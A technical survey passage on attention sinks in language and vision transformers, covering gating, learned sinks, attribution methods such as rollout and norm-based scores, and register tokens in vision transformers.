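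This remedy does not work in every model. Owen and colleagues confirmed that it shrinks massive activations in GPT-2, but their version did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, throughout training. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512 and average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. The additional key attracted most of the attention in layers 3 to 6, after which attention returned to BOS. Even in GPT-2, where the remedy did shrink the activations, attention stayed concentrated, and the additional key took a large enough share to be a sink itself.

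### The sink as a threshold

A sink can determine what a head does without adding anything to its output. The clearest example comes from OpenAI. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, in the sparsest models all but about one in a thousand. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and a person can trace a circuit by hand. Some of these models have a learned sink, a number $b$ for each head that appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

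$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{e^{b} + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the usual query-key score. The attention that goes to $b$ has no value vector to multiply, so it adds exactly zero.

One of these models has to decide whether a Python list ends with "]" or, because it is a list inside another list, with "]]". Gao and colleagues found a circuit that counts brackets:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, which thereby mark the token as a bracket.
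2. Head 125, in layer 2, has queries close to zero and the same key at every position. It therefore attends evenly to everything so far, and its output is the average of the bracket marks. It writes this average to channel 1249, where a larger number means deeper nesting.
3. Head 80, in layer 4, uses channel 1249 as its query. In a flat list the resulting scores are far below the sink's, so the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list they are far above it, and the head writes to channel 1079, which raises the probability of "]]".

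In an invented example of the last step, the sink's score is 9 and all $n$ tokens in view have the same score $s$, which is 80 times the average from head 125. Together, the tokens then receive $n e^{s}/(e^{9} + n e^{s})$ of head 80's attention.

| Text before the closing bracket | Average | Score $s$ | Attention on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 1 opening bracket | 0.05 | 4 | 12% |
| 20 tokens, 2 opening brackets | 0.10 | 8 | 88% |
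| 40 tokens, 2 opening brackets | 0.05 | 4 | 21% |

Without the sink, the share would be 100% in every row, and in this simplified version head 80 would write the same vector for flat and nested lists. List depth affects the output only through the competition with $b$.

The last row corresponds to a mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit and then found. Because head 125 takes an average, a long nested list dilutes the brackets' contribution, and the full model wrongly closes the list with a single "]". An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list makes the model wrongly predict "]]". Dilution also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so they may well count in a similar way, although nobody has shown that they use a sink as the threshold.

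This is one circuit in a small model whose designers built the sink in, and Gao and colleagues say they are only "reasonably confident" of the mechanism. But the arithmetic is the same for any head that switches between dormant and active. In the apostrophe head of Gemma 7B, an apostrophe gets the attention only if it scores higher than BOS, so the BOS score determines how good a match has to be. A description of such a head that mentions only its trigger omits the sink's score. An intervention that changes the sink's key can activate the head without changing the trigger.

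### Sinks that mark other tokens

The strongest challenge to the inert reading concerns sinks that occur later in a text. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that such sinks "catch, tag and release" tokens. A sink catches the attention of the tokens that follow it, and the head copies the sink's value vector to all of them as a shared tag. The tag remains in the tokens' residual stream, where later layers can use it to tell them from other tokens.

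They prove that the mechanism can solve a small task, which is to average the numbers that come after a separator. Each token is a vector with two entries, the number itself and a tag. Take the sequence 0.5, 0.9, separator, 0.2, 0.4, and give the separator a tag entry of −10:

| | 0.5 | 0.9 | separator | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag entry before the first layer | −1 | −1 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
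| Tag entry after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 9 | about 9 |

In the first layer, the tokens 0.2 and 0.4 put more than 99.9% of their attention on the separator, which adds about 10 to their tags. The numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so their tags stay small. In the second layer, which compares tags, the last token attends only to the two tokens with a tag of 9, about equally, and outputs about 0.3, the correct average.

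The separator adds the same vector to some tokens and nothing to the others, and the second layer can use this difference alone to locate the relevant numbers. A sink can therefore convey information even if its value vector is constant. The test with averaged massive activations cannot refute the proposal, because it leaves the value vector nearly unchanged and does not affect which tokens attend to the sink.

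The evidence from full-size models is weaker than the proof. In layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks. The head's outputs formed two groups, depending on which sink each token attended to, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. This shows that the tags persist, but not that any later layer uses them.

To test whether the model uses its sinks, Zhang and colleagues compressed it with three methods that each remove half the weights, one of which preserves the sinks better than the other two. All three compressed models did about equally well on MMLU when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the model with the better-preserved sinks scored higher, which fits the idea that tags help to keep the examples apart. But the methods remove different weights throughout the model, so something other than the sinks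 may explain the difference. The paper's abstract also overstates the theorem when it says that averaging necessitates the mechanism, because the theorem gives one set of weights that works and does not exclude others.

The final version of *Attention Sinks* (2025) adds probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. These could classify statements as true or false from the tags. The heads' output therefore varies with the content of the text, and in that sense they aren't purely inert sinks. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

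The two views may apply to different tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias and off-switch accounts are correct for the first token and that tagging describes sinks that depend on the text. The argument about BOS supports the claim about the first token, since a BOS token normally cannot contain anything about the text. *BOS Summary* (2026) removes that limit by changing the model's attention mask so that only BOS can attend to the whole prompt while the model reads it. This change is what allows the sink to pass on real content.

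A sink's value vector is the best indicator of whether the sink is active. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a classifier that uses the attention a model's sinks receive to detect the model's false statements. The classifier relies mostly on sinks with large value vectors, even though value vectors are not among its inputs. Attention to such sinks changes the residual stream, so these are plausibly the sinks whose attention is related to the answer.

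Ruscio and colleagues (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, propose another reading, that sinks give the model a stable coordinate system and form at the very beginning of training for that reason. A fixed vector could well serve as such a reference point. On this reading, as on the implicit-bias reading, a researcher choosing a baseline should keep the constant in place.

### Models with an explicit off switch

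Sun, Canziani and colleagues found almost no sinks in their gated models, but not every kind of gate has this effect. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared several kinds at Alibaba on models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are in use for any one token. In the basic version, they multiplied each head's output by a gate:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

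Here $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream at the current position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate value near zero switches the head off at that position, wherever it attends. Qiu and colleagues trained several variants on 400 billion tokens each:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
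|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each entry of the head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly vanishes only if the gate can come close to zero for a particular head at a particular position. A gate on the value vectors can't do this because it depends on the token that a head attends to, so it can't switch the head off for one position and leave it on for another that attends to the same token. A gate shared across heads can't switch off one head while another is working. Each variant that lacks a real off switch keeps much of its sink, which is stronger evidence for the off-switch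 account than the success of the best gate.

The best gate also improved performance, raising accuracy on MMLU from 58.8% to 60.8%. Using the same number of extra parameters for more heads lowered perplexity only from 6.026 to 5.953. But the gate that never goes below 0.5 lowered it to 5.900, even though the sink stayed almost as strong as before. Part of the gain must therefore come from something other than removing the sink, and Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the non-linear step that a gate inserts between the value and output matrices. The sink itself seems to do little harm to an ordinary model's performance.

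Long texts are a partial exception. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, models with and without gates scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a long-context benchmark (79.8 and 79.5). Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing how they encode position, without retraining them. After this change, the ungated model's score at 32,000 tokens fell to 37.9, while the gated model's fell only to 72.9. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the change disrupts the attention scores, which the sink depends on but a gate doesn't use.

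Gates don't always remove the sink completely. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), an end-of-text marker inserted at various positions became the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests without gates and in 71–99% of tests with them. Gates reduced the attention the marker received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly left the sink in the same place. Researchers working on gated models should still check for sinks.

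Another option is to let the attention weights add up to less than one. A variant called softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1+\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad \alpha_{i\varnothing} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

The null share $\alpha_{i\varnothing}$ is the attention that goes to no token. If all scores are strongly negative, it approaches one and the head writes almost nothing. The learned sink of Gao and colleagues works the same way but replaces the 1 with $e^b$, so each head can have its own threshold. They found that it made attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also have a learned sink in each head.

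In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the null share as a measurement in models where each layer receives a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs. They average the null share over each earlier layer's heads, and lower that layer's weight in the mix if its average is above the average for all earlier layers. In three models, combining this adjustment with softmax-1 reduced the largest activations by 82% on average, compared with the same design and ordinary softmax. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the null share, but it does show that a model can use the idleness of its heads as an explicit signal.

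In all these designs, heads are still inactive much of the time. The best gate has an average value of 0.116, with most values close to zero. The no-op now appears in the gate or the null share instead of the attention pattern, so a researcher can read it for each head and position without first finding the sink token. A gate with one number per head is the easiest to read, and in experiments by Qiu and colleagues it gave a perplexity only 0.03 higher than the best gate did.

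In gated models, attention maps can make an idle head look active. An idle head in an ordinary model usually attends to the sink, which makes it easy to recognize. A gated head can put 90% of its attention on a meaningful word while its gate is at 0.01, so almost none of that word's value vector reaches the residual stream. Detecting an idle head therefore requires measuring its output after the gate, not just the gate value, because a small gate can multiply a large vector.

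## Attention weights as a measure of importance

Attention weights are convenient as importance scores because the model already computes them and they add up to 100%. The simplest attribution is a heatmap of one head, in which each token's colour shows its weight. If the head is idle, the heatmap shows most of the weight on the sink.

Averaging attention over heads gives one map per layer, in which idle and active heads count equally. Suppose a layer has ten heads. Nine are idle and put 95% of their attention on the sink, while the tenth is active and puts 5% there. The average map puts 86% of attention on the sink, and the only head that copies much from the text has a tenth of the weight in the average.

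Maps of higher layers are also hard to trace back to the input, because by then each position holds a mixture of information from many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to deal with this. They average the attention matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent what stays in the residual stream, and multiply the results across all $L$ layers:

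$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)}, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the product of the weights along each path from input token $j$ to final position $i$, summed over all paths.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For an independent measure of importance, they replaced each word with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout. Every token can attend to every other in both models, but most language models have a causal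 mask that limits each position to itself and earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour the first tokens in those models.

### How rollout compounds the sink

With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so any share that rollout assigns to it stays there in all later layers. Suppose every other position gives the first token a share $s$ of its attention in every layer. Each multiplication then removes a fraction $s/2$ of whatever the other tokens still hold, and after $L$ layers the first token's share is

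$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)^{L}$$

In GPT-2 small, where Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention goes to the first token, this gives 29% after one layer, 87% after six and 98% after all twelve. These figures are only a rough guide because real layers differ from one another.

Rollout drifts towards the first token even if no head has a sink, though a sink speeds up the drift. If a text has two tokens and the second splits its attention evenly between itself and the first, rollout assigns 97% of the second position to the first token after twelve layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this drift happens in any causal transformer made only of attention layers, as long as its weights stay bounded. The causal mask lets a position attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and softmax gives each of these some weight,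 so every layer passes some of the position's share to earlier tokens, regardless of what the text is about.

Giving the residual stream a fixed weight in the mixture slows the drift but doesn't stop it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) replaces the fixed half with a separate attention weight $\lambda_\ell$ for each layer. The paper proves that the first token's share approaches 100% with growing depth exactly when the sum of all $\lambda_\ell$ is infinite, as it is for any constant $\lambda_\ell$ above zero. It also estimates $\lambda_\ell$ from each model's activations and compares the resulting profile over positions with the measured influence of the input tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the two was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for rollout without a residual stream. This is a large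 improvement in estimating each position's average influence over a collection of texts, but it doesn't show that the corrected rollout finds the important words in a particular text.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) show in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that as rollout collapses, the rows of $R$ also approach a common profile, so the map for one word looks like the map for any other. In their models, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. They point out that a common profile is no evidence that a model has learned anything, and that rollout leaves out value vectors, output matrices, normalisation and MLPs, so they do not treat rollout as a faithful attribution.

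### Weighting attention by what the head copies

Because a head's output is a sum of weighted vectors, an obvious correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In this example, a head attends to a sink and two words:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 16% |
| First word | 0.06 | 5 | 0.30 | 55% |
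| Second word | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 | 29% |

The sink's share falls from 90% to 16%, and the first word becomes the most important token.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this norm-based analysis and applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences. BERT's separators received large attention weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported, but contributed little to the heads' outputs. For separators, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the vector was −0.69, so the more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. These results support the no-op reading more directly than small gradients do, because the analysis measures what the heads add. The vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones, a difference that the attention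 weights hardly reflect.

The same correction helped match words in a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, Kobayashi and colleagues chose the German word with the highest score and compared the result with a reference alignment. Including lengths reduced the error rate in the best layer from 47.7% to 41.4% when they took the scores at the step where the model outputs the English word, and from 29.8% to 25.0% at the step where it takes that word as input. The raw weights did worse partly because an end-of-sentence marker attracted heavy attention but had a short vector. The gain is useful but moderate, and GIZA++, an older statistical program, still had a lower error rate of 21.0%.

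A researcher can use norm-based scores without knowing in advance which token is the sink. This helps with diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over many steps and whose sinks move between steps. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 other tokens in each of two such models. The average length of the value vectors was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. Multiplying by these lengths would reduce the sinks' scores by more than half relative to other tokens, wherever the sinks occur.

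However, these scores measure only a vector's length, not its direction. If the two words in the table contribute vectors that point in opposite directions, together they add a vector of length only 0.14 to the residual stream, although their scores add up to 0.46. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the predicted token. Vectors from different heads can also cancel, so Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's vectors from all heads in a layer before measuring the length.

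Norms also give a debatable answer when the sink writes a large constant, as Fesser and colleagues found in the deeper layers of DINOv2-G. If the sink's vector in the table had a length of 5 instead of 0.1, the sink would get 91% of the total. That describes the head's output accurately, but it doesn't explain why the model treats one input differently from another, because the head adds almost the same vector every time. Conversely, norms understate the importance of sinks that act as thresholds. The learned sink in the bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues has no value vector, so its norm-based score is zero, yet the circuit would fail without it.

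### Dropping the sink and renormalising

Many researchers simply remove the sink from the map and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one. If the sink has weight $\alpha_{is}$, every other weight grows by the same factor:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{is}}$$

In the example above, renormalising raises the weights on the two words from 6% and 4% to 60% and 40%. It multiplies the remaining weights by 10 when the sink weight is 0.90 and by 100 when it is 0.99, but by only 1.05 when it is 0.05. Renormalising therefore changes active heads very little and magnifies the leftover attention of the most idle heads, so a head that does nothing ends up with an attention map as vivid as that of a head that determines the prediction.

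How much this distorts the final map depends on whether the researcher renormalises before or after averaging the heads. In the layer with nine idle heads and one active head, renormalising each head first means the idle heads supply 90% of the map. Averaging first reduces their share to 32%, because their leftover attention enters the average at its original size. Vig and Belinkov limited the problem in another way, by excluding every token with more than 90% of its attention on the sink.

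*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses a milder version to decide how much each token of a model's answer should count in training. It resets the first $K$ tokens to the average weight and rescales the others so that the total stays the same. For an answer of 100 tokens whose first two hold 80% of the attention, those two would drop to 2% in total, and every other weight would be multiplied by 4.9. The method would not correct for a sink later in the answer.

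Removing a sink from an attention map also gives a different result from removing it from the model. *WISH* (2026) derives that blocking some tokens inside a head sends the freed attention to all remaining tokens in proportion to their weights, so most of it may go to another sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) describes this in models that answer questions about images. When an intervention stopped sinks in the image from attracting attention, in four models a sink in the text gained 10 to 21 percentage points of the attention from the question, while the relevant object's share stayed the same. A map renormalised over the image alone would have shown the object gaining attention.

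### Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient methods can measure a token's effect on the prediction instead of the length of its vector. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to the head's output, and let the value vectors include the multiplication by $W_O$. If the attention weights stay fixed, token $j$ contributes

$$\alpha_{ij}\, v_j \cdot g$$

This number has a sign, so opposing contributions cancel, and it is zero for vectors that don't affect the logit. However, the gradient with respect to $v_j$ is $\alpha_{ij}\, g$, so its length again ranks tokens by attention weight alone, a limitation Kobayashi and colleagues note. Multiplying the gradient by the input brings $v_j$ back into the score, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) identifies the result with attribution patching. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over steps from a neutral baseline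 to the actual input.

Relevance propagation divides the logit among the components that produced it, layer by layer, back to the input tokens. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) states the conservation rule that total relevance must stay the same from one layer to the next. The versions differ in how they handle attention. RelP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors, so a sink with a small value vector receives little. AttnLRP also sends relevance through the queries and keys that produced the weights.

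The second path can detect sinks that work as thresholds. If $s_{ij}$ is the query-key score, a small change in it changes the logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, (o_i \cdot g)}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\cdot g$$

Suppose $g$ has length one and all three vectors in the example point in its direction. The head's output is 0.55, and the rates are −0.41 for the sink, 0.27 for the first word and 0.14 for the second. The sink adds only 0.09 through its value vector, but its score has more influence on the output than either of the other scores. A method that holds the attention weights fixed misses the influence of the scores.

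Even so, a gradient describes only small changes. If the sink's value vector is zero, the gradient with respect to its score is proportional to $\alpha_{is}(1-\alpha_{is})$, which is 0.25 when the sink has half the attention and about 0.01 when it has 99%. Gradients therefore assign the sink almost no importance in a fully idle head, even though the head depends on the sink to stay idle.

### Comparisons on language models

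Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared many of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their own method sends the output vector of the predicted token backwards through values, queries and keys. To score a method, they replaced the embeddings of its top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They also did the reverse, keeping only the top-ranked tokens. The table combines the two tests, and higher is better:

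| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD (reading) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Mean attention does surprisingly well, beating integrated gradients on all three datasets. But the test leaves the sink out of the comparison. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens such as BOS on Known 1000, and ranked only tokens inside the passage or review on the other two datasets. Renormalising a single map would not have changed the results, because it keeps the remaining tokens in the same order. So the test is good evidence that the order of the remaining weights is informative, but it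 provides no evidence about the weight on the sink.

Rollout does worse than a random order on Known 1000, even without the special tokens, probably because its drift favours all early tokens, not only the first. The relevance-based method clearly does best on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. It isn't exact, since its treatment of softmax loses about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer.

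Other comparisons favour relevance propagation over plain gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 mistakes made by a language model. Changing the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest fixed all 60, and an average of 1.7 tokens had to be changed. The average was 2.0 for a simpler relevance method, while changing the tokens that gradients ranked highest left some mistakes unfixed. However, which method does best may depend on the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that some methods pick out a few tokens that are sufficient for the prediction, while others spread importance over everything that contributes.

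*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that earlier attention-based methods were accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others. Its method removes parts of the input, observes the effect on the output, and learns from this how much weight to give each head's attention. Unlike a plain average, it can give a weight near zero to a head whose attention doesn't predict these effects.

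### Suppressing the most-attended tokens

If attention measured importance, removing the most-attended token would do more harm than removing any other. Wu and Summa tested this in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* using Stable Diffusion 3, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in many steps. At each step, they blocked the token that received the most attention in each head of layer 12, which reduced its average share of attention from about 9.5% to less than 0.001%. They generated images for 553 prompts with and without the intervention, starting from the same random noise.

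The images matched their prompts as well as before. The average text-image match score changed by −0.0005, well within the margin of 0.002 that Wu and Summa set in advance, and a model trained to predict human preferences gave almost the same ratings (+0.0003). Blocking the top token in three layers had no measurable effect either. The preference score dropped more than under random masking only when they blocked ten or more tokens, by 0.005 at ten and 0.020 at fifty.

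The pictures did change, though. In a stricter test on 64 prompts, which blocked the same token in all heads, the perceptual distance from the original image was 0.347, compared with 0.053 after blocking a random token. The attention share predicted how much the picture would change, but not whether it would still fit the prompt. This is good evidence against using attention as a general measure of importance, but it has limits. The scores come from automated models and may miss small errors, such as a wrong number of objects. Nearly all the blocked tokens belonged to the text prompt, and nobody has checked which of them carried meaning. A share of 9.5% is also far smaller than the shares sinks receive in language models. Barbero and colleagues found that a language model trained with BOS deteriorated badly without it.

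Later work on other image generators confirms the small effect but suggests that these sinks are not empty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, intervened on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks in each of three models. The table shows the average change over four quality scores:

| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
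|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the sinks' attention scores | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
| Set the sinks' value vectors to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |

In all three models, zeroing the sink's value vector did more harm than lowering its attention score. Zeroing should be harmless if the sink is inert, so the heads probably copy something useful from these tokens. Infinity-2B is the only one of the three with a causal mask, and removing its first token from the start cut its score on a test of prompt-following from 64.56 to 11.37. That token also represents the whole picture at the coarsest scale, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of a sink alone.

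## High-norm patches and register tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into non-overlapping square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get the patch's first vector. With 14-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 256 tokens. Most designs add a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. Every token can attend to every other, and after the last layer the class token's vector represents the whole image.

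Because the class token gathers information from the patches through attention, its attention weights seem to show where the model looks. Researchers usually average the last layer's weights over the heads and lay them over the image as a heatmap. The practice became popular with DINO, a 2021 model that learned from unlabelled images. DINO's heatmaps often outlined the main object, and a program called LOST could use its features to locate objects without training on object locations. Such heatmaps rest on what *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) calls the patch integration assumption, that the model's output is an average of the final patch features, weighted by the class token's attention.

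### Patches that stop describing their own part of the image

DINO's successor, DINOv2, does better on many tasks, but its heatmaps have bright spots in uniform parts of the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to patches whose output vectors have about ten times the norm (length) of the others. In DINOv2-g, the version with 1.1 billion parameters, most patch norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, which would be about six patches in an image of 256. The high norms emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. At the input, the affected patches closely resembled their neighbours, so the model could overwrite them without losing much information.

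To find out what these patches contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
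| Car model (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm patches had lost much of the information about where they were in the image, yet one of them was often enough to identify an aircraft or a car. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models detect redundant patches and reuse them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image.

These tokens attract attention as sinks do, and sink tokens in language models have similar massive activations, but a pure no-op would not need to store any content. The large, nearly uniform vectors that Fesser and colleagues found in DINOv2-G are also consistent with storage, since information about the whole image is the same at every position.

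Much of this information seems to come from the class token. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) followed background patches through DINOv2-L on 100 photographs. The patches that later became abnormal first attended strongly to the class token, and its share of their attention peaked at 40% at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

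Ma and colleagues then capped how much attention any patch could give the class token and spread the surplus over the other tokens in proportion to their weights. The average norm of the abnormal patches fell from 523 without a cap to 173 with a cap of 10%, and to 124 when they blocked this attention completely. The class token's attention to these patches fell from 28.6% to 11.5%, even though the intervention did not change that attention directly. This graded response is good evidence that reading from the class token helps cause the high norms. It can't be the only cause, because even with this attention blocked, the abnormal patches' average norm was more than twice that of other background patches, which was about 50.

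### Trained registers

Darcet and colleagues considered the storage harmful only because it took place in patch tokens. They therefore added registers, which are extra tokens with learned starting values. Registers take part in attention like any other token, and the model discards them at the output. After training with registers, the high norms appeared on the registers, and no patch had an unusually high norm. A probe on a single register identified aircraft models 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the heatmaps, but the researchers used four in most experiments, which adds less than 2% to the computation.

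The benefit depended on the model. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and how often LOST drew a correct box around an object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs:

| Model | ImageNet, without and with registers | Object found, without and with registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 84.3%, 84.8% | 35.3%, 55.4% |
| DeiT-III (category labels) | 84.7%, 84.7% | 11.7%, 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP (image captions) | 78.2%, 78.1% | 38.8%, 37.1% |

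For OpenCLIP, LOST used the value vectors, where the high-norm patches hardly stood out even without registers. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the value matrix filters out whatever makes these patches unusual. If so, a head that attends to them copies little of their large activation, which is closer to the no-op in language models.

Registers still work in a model with 7 billion parameters. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's paper on the next model in the series, reports that high-norm patches returned at that size and that adding four registers eliminated them. Adding a learned key and value that belong to no token, which Sun, Chen and colleagues tried in GPT-2, eliminated only some of the high-norm patches. Even with registers, values in a few dimensions grew very large in all patches of all images. Removing these dimensions from the trained model made little difference, but suppressing them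 during training reduced performance.

### The neurons that create high-norm patches

Adding trained registers requires retraining the model from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for a way to add registers to a model that is already trained. In the OpenCLIP model they studied most, ViT-B/16, high norms appear right after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active on the high-norm patches. The same search in DINOv2-L led to the MLP of layer 17, where Ma and colleagues also saw the norms rise.

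Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons and tested them by moving their activity. For each of the ten neurons they selected in OpenCLIP, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set it to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention moved to that patch. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Moving the activity of random neurons had little effect, even when they gave those neurons the same high activations. The position of the high-norm patches therefore depends on what these particular neurons write into the residual stream.

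The same method shows that the neurons' activity destroys local information. OpenAI's CLIP often misclassifies a photograph if someone writes a misleading word across the object. These attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% when Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the writing, about the same as when the writing was painted over (7.6%). The probes of Darcet and colleagues couldn't establish this causal link, because high-norm patches normally occur where the image has little detail anyway.

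To make a test-time register, Jiang and colleagues added one untrained token, initially all zeros, and moved the neurons' activity to it. The high norms disappeared from the image patches, and OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. With DINOv2-L, LOST's success rate on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% with trained registers.

When Jiang and colleagues set OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero and provided no register, its accuracy at naming the main object in an image fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each head a fixed key and value, averaged from a test-time register over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. These constants contain nothing about the particular image, so for this model and this task, the register's important function is to serve as a sink with a constant output, even if a probe can find image content in it. However,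 accuracy on such a narrow task might not reveal the loss of other details.

### Which of the original claims held up

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated much of the original work on more models, including Swin and PVT, which process the image in stages of decreasing resolution and have no class token.

| Original claim | Models where it held | Exceptions |
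|---|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | DINOv2-g | DINOv2-L |
| Large models develop high-norm tokens | DINOv2-g, DeiT3-H, OpenCLIP-H and -G | Small models can have them too, including OpenCLIP-B, DeiT3-S and several PVT and Swin models |
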